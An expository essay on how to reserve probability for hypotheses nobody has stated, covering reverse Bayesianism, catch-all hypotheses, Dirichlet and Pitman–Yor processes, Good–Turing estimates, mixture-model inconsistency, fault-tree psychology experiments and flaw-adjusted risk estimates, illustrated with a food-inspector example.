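The theorem covers any scheme for choosing new hypotheses and their probabilities based on the data, including one that always overfits. It applies to forecasts one step ahead, and Sterkenburg and de Heide conjecture that forecasts about the whole future also converge, but they have no proof.

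The drawback of this rule is that old evidence does not count toward new hypotheses. If the inspector added contamination with a prior of one third, its probability would start at one third despite the five positives. A sixth positive dish would raise it to 71%, a seventh to 93% and an eighth to 98%. Testing three more dishes is easy, but some data cannot be collected again.

Ignoring the old evidence seems too strict for a plain explanation such as contaminated strips. The inspector could have estimated how often strips are contaminated before she entered the restaurant, and Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend using such background frequencies to set a retroactive prior. The forward-looking rule makes more sense for a program that searches thousands of formulas until one fits its records, because the search would have found a good fit whether or not the formula was true. A prior that penalizes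 long descriptions, like Solomonoff's, also guards against such fits. A hypothesis that spells out 30 random tosses needs about 30 extra bits, and the penalty for them cancels its advantage over the fair coin.

The failures also occur only if false hypotheses keep being added to the list after the true one. Sterkenburg and de Heide note that scientists normally look for new hypotheses only when the existing ones fit badly. Their theorems do not cover a learner that decides when to accept proposals and leave open how such a rule would affect convergence.

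### When the old ratios should change

Both the vocal and silent rules assume that adding a hypothesis should not change the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) builds a theory of choice on the same idea. Someone who considers A twice as probable as B, and then becomes aware of C, should still consider A twice as probable as B. Ordinary Bayesian learning preserves the ratios among the remaining possibilities when others are ruled out, and reverse Bayesianism applies the same rule when new ones are added.

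Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* describes cases where reverse Bayesianism gives bad results. You see your partner, who was supposed to be working late, enter your best friend's house. You become convinced that the two are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Someone then suggests that they might be planning your surprise birthday party, which had not occurred to you. The party would explain the visit without an affair, so the odds of an affair against a warm friendship should fall. Reverse Bayesianism keeps those odds unchanged.

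The same thing can happen when someone splits an existing possibility into finer ones. In another of their examples, a filmgoer wonders whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, then realizes that its language could be easy or difficult. The cinema's owner is simple-minded, which suggests easy language, and the filmgoer associates easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely relative to a comedy than it did before.

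The inspector's case has this feature too. Her two original hypotheses each combined a claim about the kitchen with the assumption that the strips work. Adding contamination as a hypothesis preserves the ratio of 3.2 million to 1 between "careless kitchen, working strips" and "careful kitchen, working strips", but it should not preserve the ratio between "careless kitchen" and "careful kitchen". If contaminated strips are equally likely in either kind of kitchen, five positives from them are not evidence about hygiene, and the odds return to roughly 1 to 1. A system that stored only a 99.99997% probability that the kitchen was careless, and kept the old ratio, would keep recommending closure after concluding that the test was worthless.

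Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be defensible in the narrower setting that Wenmackers and Romeijn consider, where the hypotheses are mutually exclusive theories. They reject the suggestion that the birthday case involves two steps, first a gain in awareness that preserves the ratios and then ordinary learning that changes them. Nothing happens between the two steps that could count as new evidence.

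*Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) shows that some difficulties remain even if we consider only mutually exclusive possibilities. Suppose you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and give each of them a probability of one half of being the singer. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. It seems natural to keep Bob and the landlord equally probable and to raise the probability that the singer is a tenant above one half.

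Suppose someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You assign a probability of one half to heads and one half to the lion. Then you learn that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side instead. If you kept heads and the lion equally probable, as you did with the landlord and Bob, the probability of heads would fall below one half, which is wrong for a fair coin. Heads should stay at one half, and the probability you give to Stonehenge should come only from the lion's half.

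The two cases have the same probabilities before the discovery and the same logical relations between the possibilities, but they differ in the background knowledge that the coin is fair. A rule that uses only those probabilities and logical relations therefore cannot give the right answer in both.

Several authors have tried to keep some form of the rule. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) argues that one must first work out how the set of possibilities changes, and only then how to extend the old beliefs to it. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalize the original model so that a discovery can rule out states that had previously seemed possible. In a preliminary note, Schipper (2025) considers an agent who is slightly unsure of her prior. Becoming aware of something new may lead her to switch to a different prior, so she appears to break the rule even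 though she applies it to each prior separately.

In *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, Romanovskiy (2022) concludes that reverse Bayesianism has exceptions but can still be part of a general procedure for revising beliefs. A designer could reasonably adopt this position and have the system keep the old probability ratios by default for complete hypotheses that compete to explain the same data. When a new possibility bears on the old ones, the system needs to recalculate from its stored data and background knowledge.

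### Whether the catch-all can have a number

Many writers who discuss the catch-all think it is too obscure to have a definite probability. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote of its "utter intractability" in 1990. Steele and Stefánsson avoid a universal catch-all by replacing the whole space of possibilities when awareness grows. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) defends the catch-all and argues that standard probability theory needs no amendment.

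As de Canson reconstructs the objection, we do not know a catch-all's content, so we cannot tell how it relates to the evidence and have no basis for giving it a probability. De Canson denies that not knowing the content leaves us without a basis. You might receive a wrapped book and be able to think only of novels and poetry collections. If the friend who gave it to you loves experimental literature, you may have good reason to think it is something else, without being able to say what. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many successful theories later failed may expect the current ones to fail too.

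Stated hypotheses also aren't always easier to judge than a catch-all. If you had never discussed novels or poetry with your friend, you might have little idea which was more likely but still be fairly confident that the book was neither. A layperson who hears the names of two theories in physics may understand them no better than "some other theory". De Canson adds that catch-alls are everywhere in probability theory. Anyone who gives a probability to rain also gives one to "no rain", which covers every other kind of weather, listed or not.

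On this view, becoming aware of a new hypothesis means telling apart possibilities you had grouped together, so the space of possibilities does not grow. When you first hear of short stories, "something else" splits into "short stories" and "something else still", just as "poetry" might split into verse and prose poems. Steele and Stefánsson call this picture more elegant than their own, but it does not settle how the probabilities should change after a split. Their counterexamples and Mahtani's concern that question.

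De Canson's examples make a good case that a reserve can rest on evidence. They are less help with Barnard's question, which was how probable particular data are given "something else". An inspectorate could look up how often an unforeseen fault had spoiled its past inspections and use that frequency as a guide to *r*. The same records would be much less useful for estimating *x*, the probability that a fault nobody has yet imagined would turn all five dishes positive.

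## Letting the number of hypotheses grow with the data

Suppose an inspectorate has logged the causes of 100 spoiled inspections and found 20 different ones, such as contaminated strips or swapped samples. To set a reserve, it needs the probability that the next spoiled inspection will have a cause not in the log.

Bayesian nonparametrics, a branch of statistics that dates from the 1970s, supplies priors that always give some probability to a new cause, so the learner can keep its prior when one turns up. All the causes occur at one time or another, so they do not compete as the food inspector's hypotheses did. A hypothesis is a complete list of causes with the frequency of each, and the prior covers infinitely long lists.

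### The Dirichlet process

Laplace's rule for coin tosses, (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2), works as though each side had already come up once before the first toss. The same device works for *M* possible causes. Treat each one as though it had occurred α/*M* times before the log began, so that the imaginary occurrences add up to α. If a cause has *n*ⱼ of the *n* entries in the log, the probability that it comes next is

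(*n*ⱼ + α/*M*) / (α + *n*)

The *M* − 20 causes that have not yet appeared have *n*ⱼ = 0, and their probabilities add up to

(*M* − 20)/*M* × α/(α + *n*)

Now let *M* grow without limit while α stays fixed. The first factor approaches one and the α/*M* in the earlier formula disappears, which leaves two rules:

- the next observation starts a new group with probability α/(α + *n*);
- it joins an existing group of size *n*ⱼ with probability *n*ⱼ/(α + *n*).

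The limit is the Dirichlet process, which Thomas Ferguson introduced in 1973. Statisticians call the two rules the Chinese restaurant process because they picture each customer either joining an occupied table, with probability proportional to the number of people already there, or sitting at an empty one. With α = 1 and *n* = 100, the probability of a new cause is 1/101, or about 1%.

*Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, 2026) defines the Dirichlet process by breaking a stick. The first group gets a random fraction of the stick, the second gets a random fraction of what is left, and so on, so there is always some left over. With α = 1, the average fraction is one half, so the groups average 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of all observations, and the tenth averages about 0.1%. The probabilities of Earman's shaved-off theories shrank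 in the same way.

The predictions depend heavily on α. With α = 1, the expected number of causes in 100 entries is only about five, so a log with 20 would be surprising. An α of about 7 makes the expected number 20 and raises the probability of a new cause to about 7%. A designer can set α by judgement, or give it a prior and learn it from the data.

### The Pitman–Yor process and long tails

Once α is fixed, the Dirichlet process's reserve depends only on the number of entries. It is 1% whether the 100 entries share one cause or have 20. The Pitman–Yor process, named after Jim Pitman and Marc Yor, also takes account of *K*, the number of groups so far. It subtracts a discount *d*, between zero and one, from the size of every group and adds the total to the weight for new groups:

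- a new group has probability (θ + *dK*)/(θ + *n*);
- an existing group has probability (*n*ⱼ − *d*)/(θ + *n*).

The parameter θ has the same role as α, and setting *d* to zero gives back the Dirichlet process. With θ = 1, *d* = 0.5 and *K* = 20, the probability of a new cause is 11/101, or about 11%. Most of that probability comes from the rare causes. A cause with one entry loses half its weight, while a cause with 40 entries loses about 1%. If the log had only five causes, the same θ and *d* would give about 3.5%.

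The two processes drift further apart as data accumulate. The table uses the expected number of groups at each size.

| Observations | Dirichlet groups (α = 1) | Chance of a new one | Pitman–Yor groups (θ = 1, *d* = 0.5) | Chance of a new one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1% | 21 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.01% | 224 | 1.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 14 | 0.0001% | 2,255 | 0.11% |

The number of groups grows like α log *n* in the Dirichlet process and like *n* to the power *d* in the Pitman–Yor process. Many real collections, such as the words in a language, have a few common kinds and many rare ones. For these collections, a Dirichlet process with a small α soon gives new kinds far too little probability. In the Pitman–Yor process, each discovery also raises *K* and so makes the next discovery more probable than it would otherwise have been, which is the opposite of the dwindling reserve that worried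 Earman.

### The Good–Turing estimate

Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate the probability of a new kind without any prior, while working at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Hide one entry of the log at random and ask whether its cause would have been new to someone who had read only the other 99. It would have been new only if that cause appears nowhere else. The chance of a surprise is therefore the share of entries whose cause occurs exactly once:

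estimated probability of a new kind = *m*₁ / *n*

If ten of the inspectorate's 20 causes occurred only once, the estimate is 10%. For the same log, the Dirichlet process gives 1% with α = 1 and 7% with α = 7, and the Pitman–Yor process gives 11%. Geneticists use such estimates to decide how many more genomes to sequence, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023).

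Favaro, Nipoti and Teh (2014), in *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics*, proved that the last two methods agree in large samples from a Pitman–Yor population, because the share of groups seen exactly once approaches *d*, and so *dK* approaches *m*₁. They also drew samples of 1,000 from a long-tailed distribution that neither method assumes, and fitted θ and *d* to each sample. In the five samples they report, the true probability of a new kind was between 9.2% and 10.0%. The Pitman–Yor estimates ranged from 8.7% to 10.7% and the Good–Turing estimates from 8.7% to 10.8%. Cerquetti (2019), in *Exact Good-Turing characterization of the two-parameter Poisson-Dirichlet superpopulation model*, showed that the agreement is exact at any sample size if one uses Good's original formula, which uses the expected number of singletons instead of the observed number used in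 the shortcut.

The Good–Turing estimate is imprecise when the log is small. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/*n*. For 100 entries, this is a typical error of up to eight percentage points, almost as large as the inspectorate's estimate. Very small probabilities are even harder to estimate. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator can keep the ratio of estimate to truth close to one for every distribution, however much data it has. And if every cause in the log has occurred at least twice, the Good–Turing estimate is exactly zero, which breaks Cromwell's rule.

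*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that avoids the zero. It uses conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's output into a set of labels that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. The guarantee fails if the set can include only labels that are already in the data. In a Dirichlet process with α = 100 and *n* = 100, the next label is new half the time, so such sets contain the right label at most 50% of the time.

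Xie and colleagues add a "joker" that stands for every unseen label. The system drops the joker only if a test provides enough evidence that the label is not new. The simplest test compares (*m*₁ + 1)/(*n* + 1) with a share of the permitted errors, such as 5%. The inspectorate's value is 11/101, or about 11%, so the system keeps the joker. A sharper version also checks whether the new input resembles the inputs whose labels appeared only once.

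### When the next observation is not like the last

The hidden-entry argument works only if the next entry could just as well have been any of the earlier ones. Statisticians call such data exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally probable. Xie and colleagues also assume this, and they distinguish an unseen label from an outlier that comes from another source.

Faults in real organizations often break the assumption. If each fault spoils five inspections in a row before someone fixes it permanently, a log of 100 entries has 20 causes and no singletons. The Good–Turing estimate is then zero, even though one entry in five had a new cause. After every fifth entry, the next is certain to have a new cause. The Pitman–Yor process with the settings above still gives 11%, but only because it doesn't account for the pattern.

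An estimate made under one set of conditions also can't be relied on under another. Favaro and colleagues analyzed two collections of gene sequences from the single-celled organism *Naegleria gruberi*. In cells grown without oxygen, 491 of 969 sequences came from genes seen only once, so the estimated chance that the next sequence would reveal a new gene was 51%. In cells grown with oxygen, it was 36%. A laboratory that switches from one condition to the other can't use either figure to predict how often it will find new genes. If it keeps growing cells with oxygen, it can project the estimate forward. The projected chance falls to 29% after as many additional sequences as the collection already contains, and is still 8% after a hundred times as many.

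The estimate also depends on how finely people sort the data. If the inspectorate logs "strips from batch 41" and "strips from batch 57" separately, it will have more singletons and a larger reserve than if it logs both as contaminated strips.

### New groups in an old form

The inspectorate can read each cause from its log, but many systems have to infer the groups from measurements. They use a mixture model, in which a probability distribution, called a component, generates each group's members. The components are often normal distributions (bell curves) with different centers. In a Dirichlet process mixture, each new group's center comes from a base distribution that the designer fixes in advance.

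The base distribution gives "something else" the definite likelihood that Barnard said it lacked. Suppose a meter has produced 100 readings that average zero and form one group. The designer assumes that the readings in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the centers of groups follow a bell curve around zero with the same standard deviation. A reading of 5 is about 326 times as probable under a new group as under the old one. With α = 1, the odds of a new group were 1 to 100 before the reading and are 3.26 to 1 after it, a probability of 77%.

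This works only for novelty of the expected form, since every new group has to be another bell curve of the same width. If the meter starts to drift steadily upward, the learner will report one new bell curve after another. It detects a change but cannot represent it as drift, however many groups it adds, because its model class doesn't include drift. Similarly, the features and cluster shapes that an image program starts with limit the new classes it can find.

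### Counting groups that are not there

People also use these mixtures to count how many kinds exist. For example, conservationists wanted to know how many distinct populations were represented in genetic data from 216 impalas. Software based on a Dirichlet process mixture estimates such counts, and biologists have used it on organisms from avocados to geckos. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, proved that if the data come from a finite number of components, the posterior does not converge on that number however much data there is, even when the components have exactly the assumed form. The theorem covers Dirichlet and Pitman–Yor mixtures with fixed settings, for many common families of components.

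The simplest case is in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013). All the data come from a single bell curve, yet the posterior probability of one group goes to zero. The reason lies in how the prior divides probability among groupings. With α = 1 and 100 observations:

1. The prior probability that all 100 form one group is 1/100.
2. The prior probability of one group of 99 and one loner is 1/99, because any of the 100 observations could be the loner.
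3. Splitting off a pair is about half as probable as keeping one group, splitting off three is about a third as probable, and so on.

The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit as the data grow. Data from a single bell curve are not strong enough evidence against these small splits to keep them from together outweighing the single group.

Miller and Harrison regard this as a misuse of the mixtures. The same models estimate the overall distribution of the data very well, since an extra group with almost no members hardly changes a forecast. Ascolani quantifies this for data from *K* components of the right form. The number of groups grows like log *n* if α is large enough, but the share of observations outside the *K* main groups shrinks almost as fast as 1/√*n*, so a hundredfold increase in data cuts that share to roughly a tenth. For the Pitman–Yor process, Ascolani expects the number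 of groups to grow faster, like *n* to the power *d*, but has not proved it.

Putting a prior on α can correct the miscount. *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani and Lijoi, 2022) showed that the posterior can then converge to the right number of groups for several families of components. Such a prior has become a condition of good practice in *CliPS* (2026), a method for identifying and describing the groups in a mixture. Another remedy is to merge or delete the tiny groups afterwards. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues, 2022) extended a merging procedure and its proof of consistency from the Dirichlet process to the Pitman–Yor process. However, deleting tiny groups is risky for a system that has to notice the unforeseen, because the first example of a new kind also forms a tiny group.

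### When the components have the wrong shape

A more direct way to count kinds is to put a prior on the number of components, assigning a probability to one component, to two, and so on. The posterior then concentrates on the true number if the components have the right form. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) recommends this approach but warns that designers can rarely expect to know the right form.

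Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved that if the true components differ even slightly from the assumed family, then under mild conditions the posterior probability of every finite number of components goes to zero as data accumulate. A mixture of bell curves can approximate almost any shape, but a closer approximation needs more curves, and with more data, smaller misfits become worth correcting. If the designer sets a maximum number of components, the posterior typically concentrates on that maximum.

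Cai and colleagues saw the effect in both simulated and real data. When they generated data from two bell curves and replaced 1% of it with draws from a distribution with a sharper peak, the inferred number of components still climbed as the sample grew. They also fitted a mixture to gene activity in up to 3,008 cells from mouse brains. With 100 cells, the number of components matched the accepted number of cell types, so the method would have seemed to work, but the number kept rising as they added cells.

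How much this matters depends on the use. Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022) ran simulations at ordinary sample sizes in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*. With the right family, Dirichlet process mixtures overcounted only a little, and a good method of summarizing the groupings could often correct the error. With the wrong family, both Dirichlet process mixtures and mixtures with a prior on the number of components could overcount considerably, though the groups were often still interpretable. The choice of family therefore deserves more attention from designers than the choice between the two priors.

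Some recent work tries to repair the family itself. *On Misspecified Error Distributions in Bayesian Functional Clustering* (2025) examines how a wrong assumption about the errors affects which group an observation is assigned to when each observation is a whole curve. Its remedies did well in numerical experiments, but it remains an open question whether the number of groups then settles on the true number.

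### Open populations

Adding components of one family will not cover every distribution that might have produced the data. Bowater (2024), in *Probabilistic inference when the population space is open*, calls the set of possible distributions closed if it consists of finitely many distributions or families with finitely many parameters, and open otherwise. Bowater argues that one cannot spread probability over every member of an open set, but can divide the set into regions and give each region a probability.

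Each listed distribution then serves as a "peg" that represents its neighborhood. In Bowater's example, four families of distributions, skewed to the left or right with heavy or light tails, represent everything that could have produced the data. A member of the left-skewed, heavy-tailed family stands for all distributions with those two features and the same mean and standard deviation. This gives a prior a meaning even in the M-open case, because a prior of one half on a peg is a belief that the truth has an even chance of lying in that peg's neighborhood.

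The likelihoods are still those of the pegs, though, and a region can contain distributions that behave very differently from its peg. If the food inspector read her two hypotheses this way, "careless kitchen" might stand for every process that produces positives at a rate closer to 20% than to 1%, including contaminated strips. Her near certainty after five positive dishes would then be correct, but she could no longer infer anything about the kitchen from it.

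Bowater also holds that data cannot be direct evidence against such a model, and rejects the usual tests of whether a distribution fits the data. This follows if the pegs always stand for regions that together cover every possibility. But it would leave the inspector with no way to detect that the truth lies far from both of her pegs, even though five positives out of five are evidence that it does.

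## Judging how large the reserve should be

The Good–Turing estimate requires a log of past cases, which many decisions lack. An inspectorate that introduces a new kind of test strip, for example, has never seen one fail. Somebody has to look at a list of possible faults and judge how much probability to leave for faults not on it, and psychologists have found that people usually leave too little.

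### The car that would not start

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they had published in 1978. They gave college students a fault tree, a diagram that branches from a failure to its possible causes, for a car that would not start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 such failures each branch caused. Two more groups did the same with trees that left out three of the named branches. The researchers warned everyone that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

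The 93 students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5% of the delays to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "all other problems". In the tree without the first three branches, "all other problems" should have received the sum of all four figures, 46.8%, but it received 14.0%.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | Share due to "all other problems" | Share it received |
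|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, other engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience. The share that the missing branches should have received was estimated from 13 other mechanics who saw the full tree. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems slightly harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing branches' share into "all other problems", compared with 16% and 28% for the two groups of students. But the groups of mechanics were small, and the mechanics still left more than half of that share unmoved.

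People assigned the rest of the missing share to the branches they could see. In the first group of students, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car less likely to fail at all, so an incomplete list can make a whole system look safer.

The shares due are other people's judgments, not counts of real breakdowns, so the experiment shows that people are inconsistent but not what the right reserve would have been. The inconsistency alone is a problem for a designer, because the reserve then depends on how many causes somebody happened to write down.

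### Why people leave too little

Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo found the same shortfall among professional managers in 1988. Their remedy was to have people generate more causes before giving a number. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, then tested three explanations:

- **Availability:** people judge by what comes to mind, and the words "all other problems" bring little to mind.
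- **Ambiguity:** people can file a cause, such as a loose battery cable, under more than one branch, so it may move to another named branch when its own disappears.
- **Credibility:** people assume that whoever drew the tree included the main causes.

In a study of why people give too little probability to causes missing from a fault tree, researchers varied the credibility of the tree's cover story and separately observed how people thought of causes and how they sorted them. Availability contributed to the shortfall throughout, and ambiguity added to it where categories overlapped. Credibility accounted for none of it. Trusting the author of a list can be reasonable, so this result removes the best justification for a small reserve.

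Generating more causes helps experts but can mislead novices. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who had to produce more causes gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who had to produce fewer. They found the longer task hard and took the difficulty as a sign that few other causes existed. In further experiments, people who knew little about the subject relied on ease in this way, while people who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled. A designer who has to ask novices should therefore request only two or three causes.

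The estimate also depends on how the question divides the options. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports five studies in which people's probabilities drifted toward an equal division among whatever options they saw. Knowledge of the subject reduced the drift, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. The drift can't fully explain the car results. Equal division among four branches would give "all other problems" 25%, and someone who started there and moved partway toward 46.8% would end above 25%, but all three groups ended below it. Still, the layout pulls answers toward 5% when "other" is one of 20 rows, and toward 50% when the form asks only "Is the cause on this list?" Asking a language model instead doesn't avoid the problem, since models often choose a listed answer over "none of the above".

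### The record of overturned theories

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that fundamental science needs a large reserve. He studied episodes in which scientists eliminated every rival they could think of and became confident in the theory that remained. Later scientists preferred theories that their predecessors had never conceived. Stanford concluded that our best current theories probably also have unconceived alternatives that are at least as plausible.

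*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* argues that if at least one missing theory is as plausible as the best stated one, the catch-all should start with at least as much probability as that theory. Suppose three theories have 30%, 20% and 20%, and the reserve for the catch-all is the remaining 30%. If experiments refute the two weaker theories without counting against the catch-all, the best theory and the catch-all each rise to 50%. Refuting stated rivals therefore cannot raise the best theory past about one half. Finding one of the missing theories may not help either, because the discovery suggests that there are more to find. It could be a reason to enlarge the reserve, whereas Earman's shaving rule would shrink it.

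The paper then objects that although Stanford's history shows scientists are bad at noticing alternatives that exist, it is not evidence that one exists in any particular case. The paper also finds it unclear which theories the argument covers. Stanford exempts problems where the possibilities are clearly exhaustive, but many of the scientists in the historical cases thought they were working on such problems.

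A list of hypotheses can also be logically complete but not very useful. Researchers on human origins could once divide the possibilities by whether modern humans evolved only in Africa, only elsewhere, in both, or not at all. As genetic data accumulated, the debate turned to how much different archaic populations had contributed to modern ones, and the four-way division no longer helped compare the serious theories.

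### What a failed search is worth

Failing to find a rival can be evidence for a theory. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) addresses theories such as string theory, which physicists trust although no experiment can yet test them. If few rivals exist, a long search is more likely to find none, and the theory scientists already have is more likely to fit all future observations. A failed search therefore raises the probability that the theory will fit them.

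Dawid and colleagues proved that a failed search for rivals to a theory raises the theory's probability for anyone who is not certain that the number of rivals is infinite. The proof relies on weak conditions, mainly that the difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of rivals and that the search is relevant to the theory only through that number. The theorem gives no minimum for the increase. People also fail to find rivals when a problem is too hard for them, and Dawid and colleagues accept that a failed search may support this explanation more strongly than it supports the theory.

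A simplified calculation shows how much depends on the quality of the search. Let *r* be the reserve before the search, and let *s* be the probability that the search would have found the true hypothesis if it was missing from the list. Bayes' rule gives

reserve after a failed search = *r*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *rs*)

If the reserve is 50% and a search for a hypothesis outside the model class finds nothing, the reserve should shrink according to how likely the search was to succeed if the truth did lie outside. An 80% chance of success reduces the reserve to 17%, while a 10% chance reduces it only to 47%.

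This also helps separate the two philosophical arguments. Stanford's history is evidence that *s* has been low in fundamental science, so failed searches should have reassured people less than they did, but it is much weaker evidence about *r*. To judge *r*, Dawid and colleagues suggest looking at similar theories. If many theories from the same research program have passed their tests, they probably had few good rivals, and a new theory of the same kind can start with a smaller reserve.

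The reserve also depends on how general the stated hypotheses are. From the 1980s, particle physicists thought there was no alternative to the Higgs mechanism, the standard account of how elementary particles get their mass, but they had no such confidence in any detailed version of it. Someone could reasonably have kept a small reserve for alternatives to the general mechanism and a large one for models missing from a list of specific versions.

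Criminal courts have to judge whether their list of possible scenarios is complete. Jellema (2022), in *Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives*, argues that a judge may presume it is, unless there is good reason to suspect that a plausible scenario nobody has thought of would make the defendant innocent. The judge should decide this by weighing the evidence for and against the existence of such a scenario. Legal scholars have proposed thresholds for conviction from 90% to 99%. At a threshold of 95%, the court cannot convict if the total probability of unstated innocent scenarios is more than 5%.

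Hahn and Hartmann (2020), in *Reasonable Doubt and Alternative Hypotheses*, ask what jurors should think when they learn that Jane, a neighbor of the accused, Alice, also had access to the shed where the murder weapon was stored. Jurors can give Jane some of the probability they had reserved for an unnamed culprit, but if they had reserved none, they have to take her share from the probability that Alice is guilty.

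### When the stated risk is tiny

A small reserve can matter more than everything on the list if the listed hypotheses make an event almost impossible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the risk if the report's argument is sound, so a reader also has to allow for a flaw:

overall risk = risk if sound × chance it is sound + risk if flawed × chance it is flawed

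Suppose the argument has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. The overall risk is then

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

This is one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so the answer would be almost the same if the report had put the risk at one in a trillion.

A 0.1% chance that an argument is flawed is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time, although lives depend on it. One safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of a disaster was below two in a billion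 per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had about a 0.3% chance of containing one.

That argument did have a flaw. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or other bodies we can observe. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, that nobody would be alive to observe a destroyed Earth, so our survival is weaker evidence than it looks. They corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The case shows that experts can miss a flaw in a safety argument even when its conclusion is true.

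Ord and colleagues look for flaws separately in an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats it. Better checking might have caught the omission of lithium-7, but Kelvin lacked the concept needed to state the right hypothesis.

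The hardest number to defend is the risk if the argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it should be. This is Barnard's problem again, since it asks how probable an event is given "something else". The answer depends on it almost entirely:

| Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
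| 0.1% | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |

The calculation therefore shows that the report has not established that the risk is low, not that the true risk is high. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10^−40 when speaking about experiments in fundamental physics. To accept such a figure as the overall risk, one would have to believe that the chance that the argument behind it is flawed, multiplied by the risk if it is flawed, is also below 10^−40.

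The possibility of a flaw should raise a stated risk of one in a billion, because almost any other value is higher. By the same reasoning, it should lower a stated probability of 99.9999999%. If the stated risk is 30%, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. The correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities. With the figures used above, a 0.1% chance of a flaw and a 1% risk if there is one, a stated risk of 10% becomes 9.99%.

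A second argument helps if it can hold when the first one fails. Two independent arguments, each with a 0.1% chance of a flaw, have a one in a million chance of both being flawed, so the overall risk falls to about one in 90 million. If they share an assumption that has a one in 10,000 chance of being false, the risk stays at about one in a million or more, however many further arguments rely on that assumption. The main safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments layered in this way. The first was that black holes would decay. The second was that, if they did not decay, they would be unable to shed their electric charge. The third was that, even if they did not decay and could shed their charge, the survival of dense stars showed that they would grow too slowly to matter.

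### Choosing and recording a number

The inspectorate with the new strips could set its reserve as follows. The figures are invented.

1. **Define the list.** It writes down the faults it has thought of and decides what would count as a new one. A familiar fault in a new batch of strips does not count.
2. **Find the nearest record.** It has introduced 18 other kinds of test, and for three of them the first serious fault was missing from the list drawn up beforehand. Laplace's rule gives (3 + 1)/(18 + 2), or 20%. Even a crude record is worth using. Slovic and colleagues note that engineers typically did not calculate a probability of failure for a new dam, although about one in 300 failed when the reservoir first filled.
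3. **Test the judges.** It asks experts for their own figures, showing some of them the full list and others a list with several faults removed. If "other" does not grow by the missing share, the experts who saw the full list have probably set it too low as well.
4. **Allow for extra searching.** It hires an outside laboratory to look for faults and keeps ten known ones secret. The laboratory finds five of them, so *s* is about 50% and the reserve falls from 20% to 11%. Faults that nobody has imagined are probably harder to find, and with *s* at 25% the reserve would be 16%. This step should count only searching beyond the usual effort, because the record in step 2 already reflects that.
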